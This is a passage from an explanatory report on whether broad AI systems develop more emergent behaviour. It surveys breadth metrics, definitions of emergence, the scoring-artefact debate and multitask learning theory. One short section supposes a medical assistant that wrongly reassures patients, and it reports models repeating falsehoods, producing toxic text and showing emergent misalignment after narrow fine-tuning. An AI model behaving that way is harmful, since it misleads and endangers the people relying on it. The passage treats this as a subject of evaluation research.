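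This approach is attractive because it accounts for abilities nobody has found yet. A developer can't honestly describe a system as limited to a fixed list of tasks if new abilities may turn up after release. But a regulator can't identify such a system in advance, and failing to find an emergent ability doesn't show that there are none. Uuk and colleagues conclude that observed emergence is a good sign of a general-purpose system, but not an ideal test for one.

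Using emergence to measure breadth would make any test of the INSYTE claim circular. A task count that includes unplanned abilities has the same problem, as do some definitions that seem neutral. Two of the proposals listed by Uuk and colleagues describe a general-purpose system as one that can accomplish a range of distinct tasks, including some it was not specifically trained for. That definition is sensible in a law about unpredictable systems, but it can't be used to test whether broad systems are less predictable than narrow ones.

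### Breadth as evenness

Mathematical definitions try to separate the breadth of a system's competence from its level. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, treats breadth as the evenness of a system's competence across contexts. A context consists of an environment, a goal and a length of time. The system's competence in a context is its expected success divided by the computing resources it uses, so if two systems do equally well, the one that uses fewer resources counts as more competent.

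Goertzel multiplies each competence score by the importance of its context and converts the results into shares that add up to 1. Breadth is the entropy of those shares, a standard measure of how evenly a quantity is spread:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{w_i c_i}{\sum_j w_j c_j}$$

Here *c* is competence in a context, *w* is the context's weight and *p* is the resulting share. With base-2 logarithms the answer is in bits. Suppose there are four equally important contexts and the systems use equal resources in all of them:

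| Competence in the four contexts | Shares | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.47 bits |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 each | 2 bits |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.25 each | 2 bits |

The last system fails almost all the time but is exactly as broad as the one that succeeds half the time, because each performs equally well on every task. Goertzel intends the measure to ignore how good a system is. He describes breadth as largely independent of the degree of capability, so the entropy is meant to be used alongside a separate score for competence.

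A drawback of the entropy measure is that a system can lose breadth by improving. If the system with four scores of 0.5 raises two of them to 0.9 and keeps the others, its breadth falls from 2 bits to 1.94. Counting tasks avoids this problem, because adding an ability can't reduce the count. The entropy also depends on how the contexts are divided. Splitting one of the four equal contexts into two, each with half the weight, raises the breadth of an even system from 2 bits to 2.25 without changing what it can do.

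*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo et al., 2021) argues that no agent with limited resources can succeed at everything, so a general agent is one that succeeds at all kinds of task up to some level of difficulty. The paper plots an agent's success rate against task difficulty and defines capability as the area under the curve. Generality is high if the curve drops steeply from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing, and low if successes and failures are mixed over a wide range of difficulty.

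If task difficulties are spread evenly from 0 to 10, an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5. An agent that solves half of the tasks at every difficulty, perhaps because it can do all the ones about numbers and none about words, also has a capability of 5, but it is far less general. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder is highly general, with a capability of only 1. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measured capability and generality in humans, other animals and AI systems, and found that some very specialised agents had high capability.

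This measure avoids Goertzel's problem with contexts, but it requires a scale of difficulty, which is at least as hard to agree on. People find it hard to multiply two ten-digit numbers and easy to recognise a friend's face, while the reverse is true for a calculator. If the scale reflects what people find hard, machines will tend to look specialised, because their failures will be scattered among the easy tasks. In that case, the measure shows how closely a system's pattern of strengths resembles a person's.

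### What a common factor shows

Another way to study generality is to give many systems many tests and see which scores rise and fall together. Psychologists have done this with people for over a century and consistently found that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, a statistical method, looks for a few hidden quantities, or factors, that would account for such correlations. If one factor accounts for most of the variation, a single number predicts a system's scores on most of the tests.

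Language models show a similar pattern. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), Ilić analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and found that a single factor explained 85% of the variation in performance. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues instead found three factors among 29 models and 27 tasks, and interpreted them as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The number of factors depends partly on which tests and models go into the analysis. Three factors are far fewer than the ten domains Hendrycks and colleagues borrowed from research on people, which suggests that the divisions between human abilities may not be the natural ones for machines.

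The research group Epoch AI uses the correlations to put models on a common scale. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, launched in 2025, combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. The method, which Ho and colleagues set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

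$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

*C* is the capability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. A computer estimates *C*, *D* and α together from the available scores. Researchers can then compare an old model with a new one even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models and benchmarks link them.

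The index measures overall capability, not breadth. It gives each model a single number, so a model that excels at coding and fails at vision could score the same as one that is fairly good at both. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Burnham, also at Epoch AI, found that the most important difference between models after general capability was a pattern typical of Anthropic's Claude models, which were strong at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics. Models with the same index can therefore differ in their strengths in partly systematic ways.

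The argument about general principles needs models to use the same internal machinery for every task. A dominant factor doesn't prove that they do, because the same statistics can arise with no shared machinery. Suppose three companies each build a product from separate networks for mathematics, translation and coding, with nothing in common between them. One company has a small budget, one a medium budget and one a large budget, and each divides its money evenly among the three networks. The company with the most money will have the best scores on all three tests, and the company with the least will have the worst. These differences in budget will produce a single factor that explains nearly all the variation in scores.

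Something like this probably happens with real models. Developers who can afford more computing power usually also have more data and better engineers, and all of these improve performance on many tasks at once. Ilić found a moderate correlation of 0.49 between the common factor and model size, so size explains some but not most of the factor. Public leaderboards also contain many fine-tuned versions of the same few models. These versions are not fully independent, so a thousand models on a leaderboard provide less evidence than a thousand independent ones would.

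The absence of a strong factor wouldn't disprove shared machinery either. Factor analysis only detects differences between systems. If every model had the same general reasoning ability and they differed only in specialised training, the analysis couldn't find the general ability. To tell shared machinery from separate machinery, researchers have to change something inside one system, for instance by training it further on one task or disabling part of the network, and check how its performance on other tasks changes.

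## What counts as emergent behaviour

Breadth is only half of the INSYTE claim. The other half concerns emergent behaviour, a term that researchers use in at least four ways:

- **Untrained behaviour:** nobody trained the system to do it or wrote it into the specification.
- **Scale-dependent ability:** smaller models lack it and larger models have it.
- **Unpredicted behaviour:** nobody could have predicted it beforehand.
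- **System-level regularity:** the system as a whole follows a pattern that people can describe without tracking its individual parts.

Whether a behaviour is untrained depends on what "trained" means. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, wrote that prompted tasks are "not explicitly included in pre-training". That is true of the training objective, but the training text may still contain examples of the tasks, just as web text contains word puzzles. Training data often includes even exact test questions. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, cite a public index with 375 entries for tests found in training data, and a study in which GPT models scored higher on old tests than on new ones.

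Wei and colleagues defined emergence by scale, meaning the number of weights, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. In a typical example, three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance, and Brown and colleagues suggested that its architecture or training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later beat chance without the changes they had proposed to either.

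Unpredicted behaviour is different from sudden behaviour. The Center for AI Policy's *Overview of Emergent and Novel Behavior in AI Systems* (2024) compares emergence in AI to water turning into steam. Boiling is sudden, but it can be predicted from the water's temperature. Conversely, an ability could improve gradually for years and still surprise people who never tested for it. Predictability also depends on the method used. Wei and colleagues claim only that extrapolating from the scores of smaller models would have failed to predict the abilities they call emergent.

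System-level regularity is the sense of emergence closest to the one in physics. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give the example of a fluid. The equations of fluid dynamics predict its flow from a few bulk quantities, without tracking the position and momentum of every molecule. The simpler description must still make good predictions, but the change doesn't have to be abrupt. For a language model, this would mean finding a small number of internal variables that explain its behaviour without reference to billions of individual weights.

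Krakauer and colleagues therefore think test scores alone can't establish emergence in a language model. Atoms form a crystal without anyone adjusting each one, whereas training adjusts every weight in a network to fit a vast amount of human knowledge. A model that has absorbed a separate rule for each situation might perform very well without containing any simpler structure. A sudden jump in scores doesn't establish emergence either, because a program missing its last component also starts working suddenly when somebody adds it.

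### Which sense the breadth claim needs

The INSYTE argument's conclusion is about untrained behaviour, but its explanation, that a system learns general principles from a range of tasks, is closer to system-level regularity. Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, at least some of which should hold before anyone speaks of emergence. One is that abilities gained on one task help to solve different tasks. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) comes closer still, requiring that a model learn a structure underlying its data and that its performance on several tasks improve sharply as a result.

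The claim that breadth produces emergent behaviour can be true even if no ability depends on scale. A small model trained on many tasks could do something it wasn't trained to do, even if every larger model could do it too. Untrained behaviour can also be predicted in advance. This matters to safety engineers because they can plan for untrained behaviour they expect, for example by testing whether a medical assistant will give tax advice.

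Evidence that a behaviour is emergent in one sense is not evidence that it is emergent in another. If a company trains models of several sizes on exam questions and only the largest passes, the ability depends on scale, but the model was trained for it. OthelloGPT, a network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, is a possible example of the opposite. Researchers found that it had formed a representation of the board without being trained to, and the finding didn't involve comparing models of different sizes. Krakauer and colleagues still consider emergence unproven in this case, partly because another study described the network's internal model as a large collection of rules of thumb.

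### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

The best-known dispute about emergence is over scale-dependent abilities. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many sudden jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is *L* tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, then

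$$\text{exact-match score} \approx p^L$$

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Probability that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

Raising the model's per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 adds only 11 percentage points to its exact-match score, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.98 adds 71. The size of the test also matters. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 would answer about one question in a thousand correctly, so it would probably score zero on a 100-question test and appear to lack the ability.

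The same arithmetic makes the three-digit addition results look much less dramatic. If each answer has three digits and errors are independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. The model roughly doubles in size between the first and second scores and grows 13-fold between the second and third, so the gain in per-digit accuracy for each doubling is smaller in the second step. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, but they found that the approximation reproduced the general shape of published results.

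Schaeffer and colleagues also tested on real models whether apparent jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored. GPT-3 models of increasing size seemed to acquire four-digit addition suddenly when only perfect answers counted. When the researchers instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs showed steady improvement. With a larger set of test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. The researchers also deliberately created an apparent jump in image classifiers that improved smoothly at recognising handwritten characters, by giving them credit only for classifying a whole set correctly.

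In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model rates the correct multiple-choice option as the most probable. This figure is suggestive, but how strong the evidence is depends on how widely BIG-Bench uses the two rules. If most of the tests use them, most claimed emergent abilities would appear under them whatever the cause.

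Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some claimed emergent abilities are artefacts of measurement, but they did not rule out emergent abilities in language models. A jump under a strict metric can also matter in practice. If an assistant like CLARA has to dial a ten-digit telephone number, getting nine digits right is useless, so the exact-match score measures its usefulness. Developers could still have predicted the improvement if they had also measured accuracy per digit.

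### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Several groups have since found jumps that remain under smoother metrics. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores against training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, instead of against model size. They compared models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights at many points during training. Models with the same loss had much the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues therefore defined an emergent ability as one with a threshold in the loss:

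$$\text{score above chance} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *L* is the loss, η is the threshold and *f* rises as the loss falls.

They checked the two exam tests with two continuous metrics. The probability the model gave to the correct answer showed the same threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25%. The models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without getting better at finding the right ones. This is good evidence against the view that metrics explain every jump, though there were only four tests, and two of them used the same problems in different languages.

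Chance also affects whether a network acquires a capability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The networks had different random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the order of the training examples. At many sizes, the networks formed two groups, one that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one that had not. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error.

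Random variation between training runs can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose 30% of training runs produce a model with a certain ability at one model size, and 60% do at the next. A researcher who trains one model of each size may well find the ability only in the larger model and conclude that it appears at that size. Large models are too expensive to train hundreds of times, so published curves usually have only one run per size.

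Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changed inside language models when an ability appeared. They used models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds for each. On a task that involved repeating an earlier sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply. The timing varied between seeds, but larger models succeeded earlier on average. The jump coincided with changes in attention, the mechanism that controls which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into a version of the model from just before the jump, that version recovered most of the performance. This is close to the evidence Krakauer and colleagues want, because it identifies a specific internal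 change and shows that the change causes the new behaviour. However, the models were small and the tasks were very simple.

For a given model design, some tasks require a minimum size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a network can solve only if it has enough layers. This proves that thresholds can exist, but the task is artificial, so we can't infer from it how many of the published jumps in performance have the same cause.

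A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in behaviour but not all of them. Sharp changes also appear in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. The review leaves open which jumps reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms. Abilities can also appear and disappear during training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found models switching between ways of generalising, even when measured by the probability they gave to right and wrong answers.

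### Scale and variety

Resolving this dispute wouldn't settle the breadth claim, which is about the variety of tasks rather than scale. Du and colleagues trained all their own models on the same collection of text, so their results can't show the effect of changing the range of tasks in it. Their method would also be hard to adapt to that question, because losses on different collections of text are not directly comparable.

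A few results suggest that the content of the training data matters, not only its quantity. Wei and colleagues found 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance but GPT-3 and LaMDA, another Google model, did not, even though both were more than twice as large and were trained with more computation. PaLM's training data had more code and more languages than LaMDA's, which fits the breadth claim. But PaLM also differed in design, including how it split numbers into digits, and nobody tested each difference separately.

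Zhao and colleagues changed the mix of data while keeping the model the same size. They reset part of a model with half a billion weights, then trained it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice exam questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most of the models couldn't answer in the right format. At 10%, only some could, and above 20%, all of them could. A change in data alone can therefore give a model a new ability. However, the experiment varied the share of exam questions, not the number of kinds of data.

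A proper test would hold scale fixed and vary only the number of task types. For example, researchers could train one model on 10 task types with 10,000 examples each and an identical model on 1,000 task types with 100 examples each, then compare them on the same held-out tasks. Both models would train on 100,000 examples in total, so if the second did better, the greater variety must have more than compensated for having fewer examples per task. If both models instead trained on 10,000 examples of every task, the second would have 100 times as much data, and any advantage could be due to scale.

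The choice of held-out tasks also matters, because a model trained on 1,000 task types is more likely to have seen one that closely resembles a held-out task. It might then succeed because it had practised a very similar task, without having learned a general principle. Researchers can check for this by measuring how similar each held-out task is to its nearest neighbour in training. They also need to run each experiment with several random seeds, since Zhao and colleagues found that identical experiments can end differently.

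### Transfer, hidden skills and sudden learning

Three other effects are easy to confuse with emergence. One is transfer, which produces untrained behaviour only when it extends to a task outside the training set. Caruana's steering experiment showed transfer without untrained behaviour.

Sometimes a model already has a skill, and a new prompt or a little fine-tuning brings it out. Krakauer and colleagues cite research that attributes many supposedly emergent abilities to training in following instructions and to larger models' better use of examples in a prompt. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise notes that some of these abilities can be broken down into memory, knowledge of language and working out the task from examples. So the size at which an ability seems to appear depends on how researchers look for it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*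 (2024), fine-tuning on one language test moved the point of emergence so early that every model version in the study was already past it. A deployed system can therefore show new behaviour after a change of prompt, even though it has learned nothing new.

Sudden improvement can also happen within a single training run. In grokking, a network first fits its training examples but fails on new ones, and much later its performance on new examples rises from chance to perfect. This is not untrained behaviour, because the network is learning the task its makers chose. Sudden improvement also doesn't require breadth. For example, the Center for AI Policy's overview mentions that the game-playing program AlphaZero rapidly began to value the safety of its king after 32,000 steps of training in chess.

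Translation illustrates these distinctions. Suppose a language model can translate French into English, and its training text included some French sentences followed by their English translations.

| Possible description | Does it apply? |
|---|---|
| Untrained behaviour | Yes, if "trained" means separate training in translation. No, if examples in the text count. |
| Scale-dependent ability | Only if smaller models trained on the same text can't translate. |
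| Unpredicted behaviour | No. Radford and colleagues expected models to learn translation from such text. |
| System-level regularity | Only if the model uses something like a shared representation of meaning, and not a store of matching phrases. |
| Transfer | Only if training on other material improved its translation. |
| Hidden skill | Yes, if the model needs only a suitable prompt. |
| Sudden learning | Only if its scores jumped during training. |

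The model's ability to translate settles almost none of these questions. The most useful test of the breadth claim would be to remove every French–English translation from the training text, retrain the model and see whether it can still translate. An easier test, which avoids retraining, would be to look for a pair of languages that never appear together in the text. If the model has seen French with English and English with German, but never French with German, then translating French into German is strictly an untrained task. Success would be some evidence that the model had learned something general about meaning, although it might simply be translating through English.

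### Abilities and tendencies

An ability is something a system can do under the right conditions, and a tendency is something it is likely to do in ordinary use. If CLARA 2 can help with a tax return, that is an unplanned ability, and it may never matter if no patient asks. Often reassuring patients whose symptoms should raise concern would be an unplanned tendency. It would require no new ability, because reassuring patients is part of CLARA 2's job.

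Abilities and tendencies also need different tests. One clear success can be enough to show that a system has an ability, so testers look for the prompt that gets the best performance. To test for a tendency, they need to measure how often the system behaves in a certain way across the situations in which it will be used. A search for hidden abilities could therefore miss a harmful tendency.

Wei and colleagues' survey of risks includes examples in which abilities and tendencies seem to diverge. Larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat common human falsehoods. But on a multiple-choice version of the same test, the largest model in DeepMind's Gopher family picked true answers much more often than chance. The results don't contradict each other, because the models and answer formats differed, but they do show that recognising the truth and tending to state it need separate measurements.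 Tendencies can also change while a model's weights stay the same. Larger models sometimes produced more toxic text, but including examples of helpful, harmless and honest behaviour in the prompt reduced the toxicity.

The INSYTE argument is mainly about abilities, but unplanned tendencies may arise without broad training. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task sometimes causes harmful behaviour on other tasks, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

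## The argument that solving many tasks requires shared structure

The second premise of the INSYTE argument is that training on more task types leads one system to find structure that the tasks share. Caruana's steering network is one example, and theorists have offered general reasons to expect this. Shared structure reduces the number of examples a network needs, and fewer networks can do many tasks than can do one task. For one kind of task, a proof shows that a competent system must represent the facts its tasks have in common. None of these arguments rules out a network that handles its tasks separately.

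### Shared features reduce the need for examples

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) analysed networks much like Caruana's. The early layers turn an input into a small set of features, and each task has its own output that combines those features in a simple way. For recognising handwritten characters, good features would ignore small shifts and rotations, which don't change what the character is. The network has to learn both the features and how each task uses them, but examples of every task help it learn the features.

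Baxter calculated how many examples of each task are enough for a network's performance in training to be a reliable guide to its performance on new examples. For a given accuracy, the number grows roughly as

$$a + \frac{b}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of tasks, *a* is the complexity of the part specific to each task and *b* is the complexity of the shared part. In Baxter's networks, *a* is about the number of features and *b* is the number of weights in the layers that compute them. The formula leaves out a constant, so the results are in arbitrary units. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 1,000:

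| Tasks | Examples per task | Total with shared features | Total if each task is learned separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,010 | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| 10 | 110 | 1,100 | 10,100 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 101,000 |

Once the network has good features, a new task of the same kind needs only about 10 units, because the network just has to learn how to combine those features.

The formula is an upper bound, so it gives a number of examples that is enough but may not be necessary. For networks whose units give only yes-or-no outputs, Baxter also proved a nearly matching lower bound. With fewer examples than that, any learning method will fail on some set of tasks, so the saving in those networks isn't just the result of a loose upper bound.

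The theory is much vaguer about how many tasks a network must train on before its features work for new ones. Baxter's upper bound grows with the number of weights in the feature layers, which could mean hundreds of thousands of tasks, but he couldn't prove that so many are ever necessary. In an experiment he describes, a network with several hundred thousand feature weights trained on 400 Japanese characters, and its features worked well enough to classify about 2,600 others. He warns that with too few tasks, the features are likely to reflect "idiosyncrasies" of those tasks.

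The guarantee for new tasks also covers only the average error over one family of tasks, which Baxter calls an environment. If the features allow an average error of 2% across the family, up to a tenth of the tasks could still have errors of 20% or more. The guarantee does not extend to recognising faces for a network that has learned to recognise characters.

The main weakness of this argument as evidence for the second premise is that Baxter designed his networks so that every task has to use the same features. His calculation shows what a network gains by sharing features, but not that a network would share them if it didn't have to. With 1,010 units of data for every task, learning each one separately would work too. The saving should matter most for tasks with few examples. If the tasks have no useful features in common, a network that has to share will do badly on its training tasks,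 and Baxter's theorem then implies only that it will do about as badly on new ones.

### Variety matters more than the number of tasks

Baxter assumed that the training tasks are a random sample from the same family as the new ones. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, replaced this assumption with a condition on how diverse the training tasks are. They considered a network that learns features from *n* training tasks and then uses them to learn a new one. Its extra error on the new task, compared with the best possible predictor, is at most about

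$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{b + na}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{a}{m}}$$

*N* is the total number of training examples across all *n* tasks, *m* is the number of examples of the new task, and *a* and *b* are defined as before. The first term comes from imperfect features and the second from learning how the new task uses them. To keep the first term constant, *N* has to grow in proportion to *b* + *na*, which is *a* + *b*/*n* per task, as in Baxter's formula.

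The new quantity is ν, which measures how well the training tasks cover the features. If no training task depends on a certain feature, the network can't distinguish the right version of it from a wrong one, and it will fail on a new task that needs it. In the simplest case, each task is a weighted sum of the features, and ν reflects how much the training tasks use whatever they use least. Suppose there are two features and each task uses only one of them:

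| Training tasks | ν |
|---|---|
| 1 uses colour, 1 uses size | 0.5 |
| 50 use colour, 50 use size | 0.5 |
| 99 use colour, 1 uses size | 0.01 |
| 100 use colour | 0 |

Two well-chosen tasks are as diverse as a hundred evenly divided ones, and far more diverse than a hundred that nearly all depend on colour. With the same amount of data, the first term of the bound is 50 times larger in the third row than in the second. The bound gives no guarantee in the last row.

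This is a problem for any measure of breadth that only counts task types. A hundred kinds of business letter might depend on the same few features, while a handful of very different tasks could cover many more. Tripuraneni and colleagues also improved on a 2016 bound by Maurer and colleagues, in which adding tasks helped but adding examples of each task did not. In the newer bound, a few diverse tasks with plenty of data can be enough.

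The result has two demanding assumptions. The right shared features must exist and the network must be able to form them, and the inputs for every task must come from the same distribution. The second assumption is reasonable for different questions about the same photographs, but not for a system that reads both X-rays and contracts. Tripuraneni and colleagues list relaxing these assumptions as future work.

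*Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) applies the diversity condition to in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its input. A model trained on only a few tasks, even with unlimited examples of each, may learn them perfectly and still gain little on new tasks. In the paper's experiments, transfer worked better when the new task was closer to the training tasks.

### Fewer solutions fit more tasks

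A more general argument doesn't depend on how the network is built. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so models trained on more tasks have fewer possible solutions. It calls this the multitask scaling hypothesis and links it to the contravariance principle, which *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) proposed to explain why artificial networks often come to resemble parts of the brain. The principle is that the harder a task is, the fewer systems can do it. For example, many more networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background than can sort photographs of real objects into a thousand categories.

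Cao and Yamins call one task harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second. By this definition, doing two tasks is at least as hard as doing either alone. They acknowledge that this is a tautology, since an extra requirement can only shrink the set of solutions or leave it unchanged. The set stays the same if, for example, a network that must multiply any two numbers is also required to square a number.

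The number of possible representations can shrink quickly as tasks are added. For example, eight objects could cover every combination of two colours, two sizes and two shapes. A representation can group them in 4,140 ways, treating objects in the same group as identical and telling different groups apart. It allows sorting by colour only if no group contains both colours.

| Properties the system must report | Groupings that make this possible |
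|---|---|
| None | 4,140 |
| Colour | 225 |
| Colour and size | 16 |
| Colour, size and shape | 1 |

The only grouping left at the end separates all eight objects. But the representation isn't necessarily general, because the system can still encode the objects in many ways. If each object gets a different three-digit binary code, there are 40,320 ways to assign the codes, and each digit stands for one property in only 48 of them. With any of the others, a system could still do all three tasks by looking up the answer for each object. On a new task that depended on colour, a system with a separate digit for colour might need only a few examples, while one with an arbitrary code might have to learn the answer for each object in turn.

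Huh and colleagues also claim that the narrower set of solutions generalises better. They argue that as training data grows, a model that fits the data also becomes better at fitting the world that produced it. This is a good reason to expect success on new examples of familiar tasks, but a weaker reason to expect it on held-out tasks, which may depend on distinctions that the training tasks never required.

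### Room for separate solutions

Under the narrowing argument, a large network could also store a separate solution for each task. If the figures in Baxter's example measured network size instead of the need for data, a network that shared features across 100 tasks would need 2,000 units, and one with a separate part for each task would need 101,000. A network with 200,000 units would have room for either. Adding tasks rules out separate solutions only when they no longer fit in the network. Cao and Yamins write in a footnote that their approach is likely to work best with networks just large enough for the task.

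Huh and colleagues accept that models can behave identically on their training data and still have different internal representations. They therefore also hypothesise that deep networks are biased towards simple solutions, and that this bias is stronger in bigger networks. If they are right, a network might well settle on the 2,000-unit solution even when it has room for the other. But the bias towards simplicity, and not the number of tasks alone, would then have produced the sharing.

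Huh and colleagues' main evidence is that capable models represent data in similar ways. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks in a standard collection represented images more similarly. Language models that were better at predicting text also had representations more like those of vision models, although the similarity reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. Models that do well on many tasks often differ from weaker ones in size and data too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of task coverage. Huh and colleagues also say their argument may not apply to special-purpose systems, which can succeed by using shortcuts.

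Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned the contravariance principle into theorems. They measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of units a layer needs to perform it. Suppose two networks solve the same task, and a linear transformation converts the activity of one into that of the other at two neighbouring layers. If the earlier layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 60, then at least 60 of the units have an individual counterpart in the other network. For minimal networks (roughly, those without redundant units), Yamins and Nayebi also proved that a match at the final layer implies a match at the earlier ones, except in extremely rare cases.

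They leave open whether real networks are minimal and whether training tends to produce the exceptions. They think large networks may use a substantial share of their units, because language models have continued to make fewer errors as capacity is added. Researchers could check this by removing units and measuring how much performance falls.

But even if real networks are minimal, similarity between two networks does not show that either one shares parts across tasks. Two minimal networks trained on the same twenty unrelated tasks could each have twenty separate parts that match perfectly between the networks. The second premise requires the same part of a network to serve several tasks, and the similarity that Huh and colleagues measured does not show this either.

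Some sets of tasks may even favour separate modules over shared structure. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proved that the internal structure a capable agent needs depends on its tasks. Tasks that fall into separate blocks favour an agent that organises its information into corresponding modules. Broader training could therefore produce more modules instead of more sharing.

### A proof for one kind of task

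Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) proved in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* that in one setting a system must represent the quantities behind its tasks. For example, an agent might have to judge how much food and water a place offers. It receives only a series of noisy measurements of these quantities, which a fixed process has scrambled without losing any information. It then answers several yes-or-no questions at once, such as whether there is more than a certain amount of food, or whether a weighted sum of food and water is above some level. Each question corresponds to a straight line on a graph of food against water, and the agent has to judge which side of the line the true point is on. An optimal agent gives the correct probability of "yes" for every question, given what it has observed.

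The theorem requires at least as many questions as hidden quantities. The questions' boundaries must together depend on every quantity and every combination of quantities, and the measurements must contain some noise. Under these conditions, the internal state of an optimal agent must contain the best estimate of all the hidden quantities. If the agent's output function has the usual S-shape, a weighted sum of its internal activity gives this estimate, at least approximately. When there are many more questions than quantities and the boundaries are random, the theorem also guarantees that the agent represents the quantities along perpendicular directions. Vafidis and colleagues call such a representation disentangled.

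The proof works because a probability reveals a distance. If the agent is almost certain of the answer, its estimate must be far from the boundary, and if it is undecided, the estimate must be close. For measurements with normally distributed noise,

$$\text{distance from boundary} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{t}}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where *p* is the probability of "yes", σ is the size of the noise, *t* is the number of measurements and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose σ is 0.2 and the agent has taken four measurements, so that σ/√*t* is 0.1. It gives an 84% chance that food is above a reference level and a 16% chance that water is. These probabilities are one standard deviation above and below even odds, so its estimates must be 0.1 above the reference level for food and 0.1 below it for water. The same two numbers answer a question that nobody asked. The chance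 that food and water together exceed their combined reference level by 0.05 is about 36%.

Without noise, every correct answer would be yes or no, which shows which side of the boundary the quantities fall on but not how far they are from it. If there were fewer questions than quantities, some combination of the quantities would not affect any answer, so the agent could ignore it. The number of questions required grows only in proportion to the number of quantities, so ten quantities need ten suitable questions, even though there are 1,024 combinations of high and low values.

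Real networks are not optimal, but the theory allows for some error. If a network's mistakes on different questions are independent and average out to zero, the error in the estimate falls roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions would roughly halve it.

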